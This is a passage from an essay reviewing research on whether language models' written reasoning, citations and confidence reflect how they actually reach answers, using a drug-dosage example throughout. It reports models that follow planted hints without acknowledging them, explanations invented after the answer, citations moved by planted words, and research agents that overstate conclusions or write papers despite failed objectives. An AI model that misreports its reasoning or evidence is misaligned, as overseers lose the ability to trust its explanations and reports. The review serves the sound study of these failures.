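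Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the right answer to every example question in the prompt was (A). This pushed the models towards (A) on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

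Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Five kinds of hint added text to the prompt, and these made the models switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times, or in about a third of their replies. To check whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether it relied on the hint. A second method counted the hint as acknowledged if the reasoning contained certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

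| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
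| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor's hint. Nearly all the replies seem to have mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on the professor's opinion. A model can mention a hint, offer its own argument, and still have given its answer because of the hint. A keyword search would count that as honest reporting.

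Overall, Claude judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of switches, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, perhaps because Young used more explicit hints. Such a large difference for the same model shows that these percentages depend heavily on the test.

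By Claude's count, the models followed a hint without acknowledging it in 3,115 replies, about 10% of all replies to questions with a text hint. Some of these may not be failures, because a model may have switched to the hinted answer by chance and had no influence to acknowledge. In a sixth condition, Young added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and the models still switched to it 186 times. Some of those switches may have been chance, and so may some of the 650 in the first row of the table.

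Users often see less than these figures suggest, because many products hide or summarise the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation for some of it is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a nurse who saw only the final answer would rarely learn that a colleague's remark in the prompt had changed the dose.

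### What an omission shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A pharmacist who justifies a dose by citing the formulary might not mention that a colleague told her where to look. The colleague influenced her answer, but the formulary is still her reason for it.

This is a fair point about influences in general. It is less persuasive when the hint supplies the answer and the model would have answered differently without it, because an explanation that leaves out the hint then omits what changed the answer.

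Zaman and Srivastava first tested whether explanations omitted the hint because space was limited. Using three small Llama and Gemma models, they sampled 128 replies to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several replies would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and a professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 replies. But if every reply were equally likely to mention the hint, a chance of about 13% per reply would produce that result, since $1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89$, and a user normally reads only one explanation. The other two models stayed below 50%, and when the hint was in metadata or visual markings, extra replies hardly raised the chance for any of the three.

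They also tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer even when it omits the hint. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In another, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning, then checked whether the answer it gave without written reasoning changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This second test is closer to a test of basing, because a changed answer suggests that the original answer depended on what the step stated. It is lenient, though, because an explanation needs only one such step to pass.

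They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the reasoning that the model writes without the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning it writes with the hint. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

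Suppose that without the hint, the dosage system writes out its reasoning and gives 500 mg a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning might raise the probability to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Leaving the hint out but substituting the reasoning that the hint prompted might raise it from 10% to 60%, an indirect effect of 50 points.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's hint had an indirect effect on the answer, through the written reasoning, in all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The direct effect, which bypasses the reasoning, was usually larger when the metadata gave away the answer. So the written reasoning often influenced the answer, but the hint also influenced it directly.

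A model's written reasons can be rationalisations even when a hint affects its answer indirectly, through those reasons. Suppose Lehrer's superstitious lawyer reads in the cards that his client is innocent, then looks for arguments until he finds one convincing. He may then believe in the client's innocence because of the argument, which on McCain's account may be a direct cause of his belief. But if the cards had indicated guilt, he would have looked for arguments for guilt. Likewise, a model's answer can depend on its written reasons even though the hint determined which reasons it wrote.

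All of these results depend on a model that judged whether each explanation mentioned the hint, and it was often wrong. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with the three dots and the forgotten steps on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

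If a model settles on an answer before it writes its reasoning, that reasoning can't have produced the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from some premises.

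The researchers recorded each model's internal activations just before it began reasoning. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model later answered "yes" and "no", then used the difference between the two averages to predict its answers to new questions. In another test, they took 50 correct answers for each model and task and either removed the reasoning or replaced it with similar reasoning that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

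| Task | AUROC for predicting the answer in advance | Answers that changed without the reasoning | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the activations predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning, and removing the reasoning rarely changed the answer. But misleading reasoning changed most of the answers about anachronisms.

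Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote its reply. This reversed the answer often, and more often than pushes of the same size in unrelated directions. Some of the new explanations were made up. One model supported its reversed answer about sport by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected that same statement.

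Such examples were not the most common result. In a sample of 200 reversed answers, GPT-5 mini classified 108 explanations as using false premises that did not support the answer, 47 as using false premises that would have supported it if true, 40 as using true premises that did not support it, and five as sound. Many of the pushes therefore seem to have damaged the reasoning in general. The researchers also kept pushing while the model produced its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly, without changing any earlier commitment.

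#### Early does not mean unfounded

A model can give its answer before its reasons and still have based the answer on those reasons. One question about anachronisms described a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. A model might detect the conflict between the phone and the Second World War as it processes the sentence, reach its answer, and then write down that reason. Similarly, a pharmacist might multiply 15 by 20 in her head and then write out the calculation. Cox and colleagues found some evidence for this interpretation, since the direction they used seemed to represent general concepts such as "impossible" rather than just "yes" or "no".

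A model can explain its answer by describing a method it did not use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had developed its own way of adding during training.

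The model's description is a good argument that 36 + 59 = 95. The method it used may also be reliable, so a reliabilist could call the answer justified even though the model misdescribed how it got there. But the description would mislead anyone who used it to predict the model's errors. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas a system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit might make different errors.

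### The point after which reasoning changes nothing

Models trained to reason at length seem to depend more on what they write. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, they were less able to predict its answers in advance on three of the four tasks, and pushing its activations had almost no effect.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models reach their answers on harder problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, to track how its answer and its confidence changed. In GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on one set of mathematics problems, the biggest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second biggest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence that causes this jump the commitment boundary, because the answer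 usually stays the same from then on.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after only 13–23% of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS 20B took 43–68%. Much of the later text was hedging and rechecking, which could make it look to a reader as if the answer was still undecided.

The researchers also altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on problems from a difficult mathematics contest. They either cut the text off at the boundary and altered numbers in what remained, or kept all the text and altered only the numbers after the boundary.

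| Share of numbers altered | Answers kept when the changes came before the boundary | Answers kept when the changes came after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

These results support the reply that models need written steps to solve hard problems. The model also tried and rejected other answers before the boundary, as we would expect if it was still solving the problem. But Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the models answered correctly without any reasoning, so the study doesn't show how often written steps are necessary. Cox and colleagues found that the need for them depends on the task. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

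The evidence that later reasoning does nothing is weaker. When the researchers altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text could still affect the result. Also, checking a correct answer usually leaves it unchanged. If the nurse multiplies 15 by 20 again and still gets 300, her answer stays the same, but she would have caught a mistake if she had made one. Researchers could test whether a model's rechecking works like this by planting an error before the boundary and letting the model continue. Scalena and colleagues made the model answer at once, so it had no chance to find the error.

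### People invent reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give reasons for their choices that had little to do with how they chose. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it. We don't usually conclude from such findings that people never believe anything for good reasons, so we shouldn't conclude this about models from a few invented explanations.

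This reply counters the claim that all of a model's explanations are inventions, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is accurate, and it could equally make us more suspicious of people. Chacón Sartori also contrasts language models with skilled craftsmen, who may work well from experience without being able to explain what they do. An apprentice can tell from the craftsman's silence that there is no explanation to rely on, whereas a model will produce a fluent explanation whether or not it has anything to do with how the model works.

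Researchers can test a model's stated reasons in ways they can't test a person's. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't return a shopper to the moment before her choice and rearrange the stockings, but researchers can rerun the same model with a single word of the input changed, as often as they like. They can also alter the internal states of an open model while it runs.

### Judging the argument on its merits

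If an argument is good, how the model came to write it matters very little to a reader who can check every step, as the nurse can with a formulary calculation.

A reader who can't check everything has to treat the argument partly as evidence that the answer is right. How strong that evidence is depends on how easily the system would have produced an equally convincing argument for a wrong answer. Suppose 80% of its answers are right, and it gives a convincing argument for 95% of them. If it also gives one for 90% of its wrong answers, then an answer with a convincing argument has a probability of

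$$\frac{0.80\times0.95}{0.80\times0.95+0.20\times0.90}\approx 0.81$$

of being right, hardly more than before. If it can give a convincing argument for only 20% of its wrong answers, the probability is 95%. A system that first picks an answer and then writes whatever will support it is likely to resemble the first case more than the second.

Readers also cannot reliably tell from an argument's style how it was produced. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied a way of making training data in which a model sees both a question and its answer, and writes reasoning to connect them. They measured how much easier each token of the reasoning was to predict for a model that could see the answer than for one that could not. Telling the model not to reveal the answer made its reasoning share fewer words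 with the answer but depend on it more by this measure.

### Evidence that an answer rests on its grounds

To show that the answer of 300 mg depends on the formulary page and the child's weight, researchers would have to change these one at a time. They would also have to change things the explanation doesn't mention, such as a colleague's suggestion of 300 mg in the prompt. The drug should be invented, so that the system can't have learned its dose in training.

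| Change to the prompt | If the answer rests on the page and the weight | If it rests on a common figure | If it rests on the colleague's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 mg | 300 mg | 300 mg |
| The page lists 10 mg per kg | 200 mg | 300 mg | 300 mg |
| The child weighs 30 kg | 450 mg | 300 mg | 300 mg |
| The colleague suggests 500 mg | 300 mg | 300 mg | 500 mg |

All three explanations predict 300 mg for the original prompt, but three further runs would distinguish them. More runs with other doses and weights would rule out a coincidence, and runs with real drugs would show whether the system relies on pages in ordinary use.

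A real drug complicates the test because an answer can have two grounds, each sufficient on its own. If the system has learned that the dose is 15 mg per kg, it might ignore a page altered to list 10 and still output 300 mg. It might even have good reason to treat the altered figure as a misprint. The unchanged answer would then not show that the original page had played no part. Similarly, a pharmacist who refuses to follow an obvious misprint may still use the formulary for other doses.

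These tests show what the answer depends on, but not whether it depends on the written explanation. To test that, researchers can change the explanation, for example by replacing "15 mg per kg" with "10 mg per kg" in the chain of thought while leaving the page unchanged. If the answer stays at 300 mg, the explanation may still be accurate, because the system may have worked from the page internally. Researchers could then look for the internal state that represents the figure of 15 and change it to 10. An answer of 200 mg would show that the calculation used the figure the explanation cites.

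The answer must also depend on the page in the right way. A system that multiplied the child's weight by whatever number appeared near the drug's name would pass every test in the table. But if the page said that 10 mg per kg had proved ineffective, the system would still use that number to calculate the dose. The page would then influence the answer without supporting it, as in the case of Sylvia and the teacup.

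## Can a model tell when the evidence supports its answer?

A system can take its answer from a formulary page and still misjudge how well the page supports that answer. Most experiments on confidence can't show whether a model is judging how well the evidence supports its answer or only estimating whether the answer is correct, because well-supported answers are usually right.

### Four kinds of evidence

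Researchers could separate the two judgements with an invented drug whose correct dose is 15 mg per kg. They would give a model the correct formulary page, no page, a page on storing the drug, or a misprinted page from a normally accurate formulary, then ask it to judge a proposed dose for a 20 kg child. The model would rate how likely the dose is to be right and, separately, how well the material supports it. The researchers would then reveal that the correct dose is 300 mg and ask for both ratings again. A good judge would answer as follows.

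| Material | Proposed dose | Chance of being right, before the reveal | Chance of being right, after it | Support, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct page | 300 mg | High | 100% | Strong |
| No page | 300 mg | Low | 100% | None |
| Page on storage | 300 mg | Low | 100% | None |
| Misprinted page | 200 mg | High | 0% | Strong |

Before the reveal, the two ratings agree in every row, so a model that could only estimate correctness would pass. Afterwards, they differ in three rows. A model that can judge support should now rate the 200 mg dose as well supported but false, which a model that can only estimate correctness cannot do.

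### How confidence responds to evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested conditions close to these four, though they asked only for confidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions from science, trivia and school mathematics, each with an explanation altered in various ways by language models. GPT-4o's results on 200 questions from each of two sets were as follows.

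| Evidence | Science: confidence | Science: accuracy | Mathematics: confidence | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% | 92.4% | 24% |
| The original explanation | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97% |
| An explanation of another question | 86.1% | 70% | 89.0% | 19.5% |
| An explanation with its sentences replaced by conflicting ones | 87.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
| The original plus some conflicting sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 96% |
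| The right answer, reached by bad reasoning | 90.2% | 88% | 83.0% | 54% |

Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered both confidence and accuracy, although in principle it should affect neither. Since accuracy fell, some loss of confidence was appropriate. When Kim and colleagues took the irrelevant text from a completely different subject, the results moved closer to those with no evidence.

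The last row comes closest to separating support from correctness. For the science questions, the explanation reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. GPT-4o was right 15 percentage points more often than with no evidence, yet its confidence fell by about two points. It should have become more confident if it was judging whether its answer was correct, and given the bad reasoning little weight if it was judging whether the evidence supported that answer. The result is only a hint that GPT-4o was judging support, because it was still about 90% confident, and Kim and colleagues found no significant difference in stated confidence between reliable and unreliable evidence.

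The conflicting explanations are a poor substitute for the misprint. GPT-4o still answered about two thirds of those science questions correctly, so its average confidence covers both answers that followed the false explanation and answers that rejected it. In mathematics, a careful reader can find the errors in a wrong calculation, so the calculation gives little support for its answer. A nurse can't find a misprint by reading carefully, because nothing else on the page conflicts with it.

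In a second experiment, every explanation contained the right answer but came from a stronger or weaker source, such as a reputable authority or an anonymous online post. Stated confidence was significantly higher with the stronger evidence, but accuracy sometimes fell. Kim and colleagues describe this as overconfidence. However, a model judging how well evidence supports an answer is right to give a reputable source more weight, even if that leads to more mistakes on one set of questions. Scoring the model on calibration alone would penalise it for this.

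### Is there enough here to answer?

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers (retrieval-augmented generation). *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, examines whether a model can tell if the documents are enough to answer the question. It counts documents as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from them, even if that answer is wrong. For a question about a drug's dose, a formulary page with a misprinted dose would therefore be sufficient, but a page on how to store the drug would not. Documents that contradict each other or leave the matter open are also insufficient.

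A model doesn't need an answer key to judge whether evidence supports an answer. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels of whether documents were sufficient to answer a question in 93% of 115 cases. Checking whether the documents contained the correct answer matched the labels in 81%. The researchers had made the cases hard by adding closely related text that did not settle the question, so this is good evidence that a 2024 model could tell sufficient documents from merely relevant ones. It is weaker evidence about misleading documents, because the cases came from standard question sets, whose sources are probably mostly accurate.

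When the same kinds of model had to answer questions, they often behaved as if they had made no such judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions when given no documents and 52% when given documents. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this fall was appropriate, since some of the documents contained the answer. But when the documents were insufficient, the models gave many wrong answers instead of declining. They also answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly, and not all of these answers were lucky guesses, because a model can combine an incomplete document with something it learned in training.

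Joren and colleagues then used both a model's own confidence and another model's label of the documents as sufficient or insufficient to decide when the model should answer. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of the model's answers that were right by up to about 10 percentage points, though the label added nothing in one of their tests. Where the label did help, it must have contained information that the model's confidence did not reflect.

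### Choosing a source to cite

A system that cites a document for each sentence is in effect judging which document supports that sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation correct if the document supports the sentence, and faithful if the sentence also depended causally on the document. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany might write this from memory and then attach any document that agrees, which would make the citation correct but unfaithful.

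*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) looked for citations added after the answer was formed. It took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model built to cite sources, and appended them to documents that did not support those answers. The model then cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

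Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that such figures need a control. When they added words to documents that a smaller model had already cited for something else, the model cited those documents 79–90% of the time. But it cited the unaltered documents every time, because the researchers had chosen documents it was already citing. The high rates therefore reflected how they had chosen the documents, not the added words.

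The effect remained under the control for relevant documents that the model had not previously cited. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to the altered document for 9–15% of its claims. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

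The test shows that the model sometimes mistook shared words for support. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on these questions is unfaithful, but the test doesn't establish this, because a citation that moves when someone plants matching words may still have been faithful before. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers, did no better on the test. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so the rewards had at most a small effect on how often the agents mistook shared words for support. All four models had only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

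### When the truth gets in the way

A model can call a dose well supported but false only if its judgment of the truth doesn't change its judgment of the evidence. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time failed at a much simpler version of this task. Its test, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and fact, built from 500 true statements and 500 false ones.

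In one task, a user states a belief and asks the model whether they hold it. When a user said they believed that "octothorpe" was another name for the % symbol and asked whether they believed this, GPT-4o said no, because the word refers to the # symbol. It had answered a question about the symbol instead of the one about the user. Across 15 models, accuracy on such questions averaged 92.1% for true beliefs and 54.4% for false ones. Accuracy was 80.7% when the false belief was someone else's.

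The models could therefore often separate belief from truth, but found it harder when the mistaken person was the user. Training that encourages models to correct users may explain some of this. Some of the failures are also debatable. GPT-4o sometimes replied that only the user could know what they believed, which is unhelpful but has some basis, since people can misreport their beliefs. Suzgun and colleagues tested models that are now two years old, so the percentages may no longer apply. The same kind of mistake would still matter in a dosage system. If asked whether a page that misprints the dose as 200 mg supports that answer, the system might say no only because it had learned that the right dose is 300 mg.

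### Changing the data behind an answer

A much more recent experiment comes close to the four-condition design. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, each with a dataset that supported one answer. They also made other versions of each dataset. In one, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. In another, they reversed it, so that the data supported a different option. They confirmed each change with a statistic chosen in advance.

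The three Claude models tested, including Opus 5.5, got 95% of the questions right with the original data and 83% with no data. After the researchers withdrew the evidence, the models reported in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they still chose the original answer. One agent, asked which gene identifies a type of cell found in blood vessels, reported that PECAM1 was missing from the data and then answered PECAM1 because it was "the only option left".

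That answer may still be justified. Ruling out the other options can be good evidence, and a biologist who already knows the gene has good grounds for naming it without any data. Zhang and Li measure "evidence-grounded accuracy", the share of runs in which the agent originally answered correctly, responded when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. The Claude models averaged 41%. This estimates how often their answers depended on the data, not how often they had adequate grounds.

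When the researchers reversed the evidence, 61% of runs followed it and 30% kept the original answer. Background knowledge seems to have been a major reason for keeping it. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless labels raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. An expert might sensibly distrust data that contradict established biology, but most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

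The agents also had to report whether the data supported their answer. After a reversal, agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs where they followed the new evidence and 13% of the runs where they kept the original answer. The original answers matched the real biology, so these reports followed the supplied data rather than the truth. This is the best evidence here that current models can judge whether data support an answer. The agents that followed the reversed data may have believed their answers, in which case their confidence would have matched the support they reported. The agents that kept the original answer are more informative because they rarely claimed full support for the answer they chose.

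Whether a model assesses support also depends on its instructions. Zhang and Li had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the runs, giving each the original answer key. A run that followed the reversed data outscored one that didn't in only about 10–12% of cases. The figure rose above 70% when the instructions told the judges to grade whether the answer followed from the data, not whether it matched the key. Evidently the judges could already assess support to some extent, but had graded correctness because the first instructions asked for it.

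The agents' behaviour also depended on the choices available. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the credit agents received for the original answer after a withdrawal fell by more than half, and their accuracy on the original data did not change. Without that option, the agents had been unable to show some of what they could detect. The test had only 18 questions from one field, so the exact percentages could easily change on another set.

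### Research agents and their conclusions

On a multiple-choice question, the researchers know which answer the data support. In open-ended research, an agent also has to decide how strong a conclusion its results justify. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

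The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised poorly chosen data and experiments, unclear writing, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. In one project, the agent looked for a way for models that make predictions from tables to detect when new data differ from what the models were built to handle. It tried several signals inside one such model, found that none worked well, and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

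In its own final review, the agent made almost the same criticism, that failure with six hand-designed statistics does not show that nothing would work. So a model could detect the gap between the evidence and the conclusion, at least when its task was to review. The agents usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. That is a legitimate way to fit a claim to weak evidence, but it does not strengthen the evidence, and the agents still had time and money for better experiments.

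The quality of the self-reviews is harder to judge. They never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. They were also more lenient than the human reviews, mostly giving a "weak reject". Kirgis and colleagues would have needed to give the same reviewer some good papers to test whether it could tell them from bad ones.

The agents' main difficulty seems to have been judging how much a given result showed. They gave up their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after small tests that were too weak to refute them, and then kept to their new direction despite repeated bad reviews. But they did drop attractive claims when results went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results in the papers.

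Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they had their own preferred approaches to the questions. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems. The instructions required a paper, with no option to report that the work did not justify one. As with the biology questions, this may have led the agents to commit to conclusions they could have recognised as weak.

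### Do agents revise their conclusions?

A larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents often fail to use the evidence they collect. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, such as identifying an unknown molecule or the metals dissolved in a solution. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the written records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and mark how the steps were connected.

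| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

The labels seem fairly reliable, since they matched human labels 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 records. The percentages are harder to interpret. The 26% is a share of all the records, including any in which the agent's first hypothesis was right and there was nothing to revise. A better measure would count only the cases where evidence went against a hypothesis. Results went unused most often in routine tasks such as running a simulation (82%, compared with 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses), but there may be little to infer from each step of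 a routine task. The records also contain only what an agent wrote, so it may have used some results without mentioning them.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents work cannot justify the scientific knowledge they produce. That seems too strong if applied to every result. If an agent ignores one measurement but has three others that establish which metal is in the solution, its answer is well supported. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that an agent's conclusion accounts for everything the agent found.

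More recent agents still have this problem. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 of 105 submissions by nine agents working on open research problems. Some agents treated limited checks as proof that they had finished a task, or accepted results despite contradictory evidence. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had not met the scientific objectives, but it still went on to write the paper.

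Some developers now require agents to record their beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only planned its work moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never stated a belief and updated it. The paper proposes a protocol that requires the agent to give each hypothesis a degree of belief and link every change in that degree to particular evidence. *EvoSCM* (2026) has the agent maintain several competing causal models of what it is studying, so that a failed prediction counts against a specific model. Such records help people check whether a change of belief was reasonable, but an agent could fill them in carefully and still give a weak result too much weight.

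To test whether agents give evidence the right weight, researchers could let an agent reach a conclusion and then show it either strong or weak evidence against that conclusion. An agent that revises in both cases gives weak evidence too much weight, and one that revises in neither gives strong evidence too little. The reversals in Zhang and Li's experiment don't test this, because each run started fresh with one version of the data, so the agent had no earlier conclusion to revise.

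### The ratings no one has collected

None of these studies asked a model for both ratings under all four conditions. Studies have measured both confidence and support when the evidence was adequate, but mostly in different experiments. Kim and colleagues measured confidence, but not support, when the evidence was absent or irrelevant. The withdrawn data in the biology experiment resemble the irrelevant page, because the agent still had a large dataset on the right subject but without the key evidence.

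The largest gap is in the misleading condition. Zhang and Li's agents often reported that reversed data supported their answers, but no one then told them the real answer and asked whether the earlier one had been well supported. Suppose a model rates the support for 200 mg at 90 out of 100 and is then told that the dose should have been 300 mg. If it lowers its rating to 20, the first rating was probably an estimate of correctness rather than support. If the rating stays near 90 while its confidence in the answer falls to almost zero, the model has judged support separately from correctness.

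The lucky guess needs the same test. When a model is told that an unsupported answer of 300 mg was right, its rating of the support should not rise. This test also detects a model that rates every answer as well supported, which would pass the test with the misprint.

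## Can a system establish its own reliability?

In almost every experiment so far, researchers compared a model's self-assessment with an external standard, such as an answer key or an expert's grade. Hospital staff can do the same by testing their dosage system on drugs whose correct doses they already know. The system would find it much harder to establish its reliability by itself, because it would have to use the abilities in question.

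### A gauge that confirms itself

The philosopher William Alston discussed the human version of this problem in 1986. Suppose someone tries to show that eyesight is reliable by listing hundreds of occasions on which they seemed to see a cup and there was a cup. The list doesn't include the claim that eyesight is reliable, so the argument doesn't assume its conclusion. But the person's only evidence that the cups were there is that they saw them. Alston called such arguments "epistemically circular". He thought this one could still justify its conclusion if eyesight is in fact reliable. But such arguments don't help anyone decide which sources to trust, because a crystal-ball gazer could use the ball to confirm its own readings in the same way.

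In 2000 Jonathan Vogel used a similar case against reliabilism. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. Whenever she looks at it, she forms two beliefs, such as "the gauge reads full" and "the tank is full". From these she infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable. Every step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, although she has never checked the tank. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping".

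The problem seems to be that Roxanne's test could not have shown the gauge to be unreliable. If the gauge had been stuck at full, she would have recorded the same perfect score.

Philosophers once widely assumed that valid reasoning from well-supported premises always supports the conclusion, but Wright (2012), in *Replies Part IV*, notes that many now reject this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* discusses a girl who looks just like Jessica, who has a twin. The girl's looks support the belief that she is Jessica only if we already have some reason to think she isn't the twin, so her looks can't rule out the twin. A passport in Jessica's name can rule out the twin because it supports the belief without any such prior reason. Roxanne's readings are like the girl's looks, and measuring the fuel with a dipstick would be like checking the passport.

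A dosage system would be bootstrapping if it listed 100 doses, checked each one by recalling it again, and reported a score of 100 out of 100. A language model has one advantage over Roxanne, because it can answer the same question several times and the answers may differ. If they do, at least one is wrong, so a system can discover some of its own unreliability without outside help. Agreement is less informative, because it is evidence against random errors but not against an error the system makes every time.

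Outside feedback avoids the circularity. If the hospital gives the system its scores from a test with an answer key, the system has evidence of its reliability that did not come from its own answers. It may still fail to use that evidence, as the models in Wang's MIRROR experiment failed to do when they were told their scores.

### What a second opinion adds

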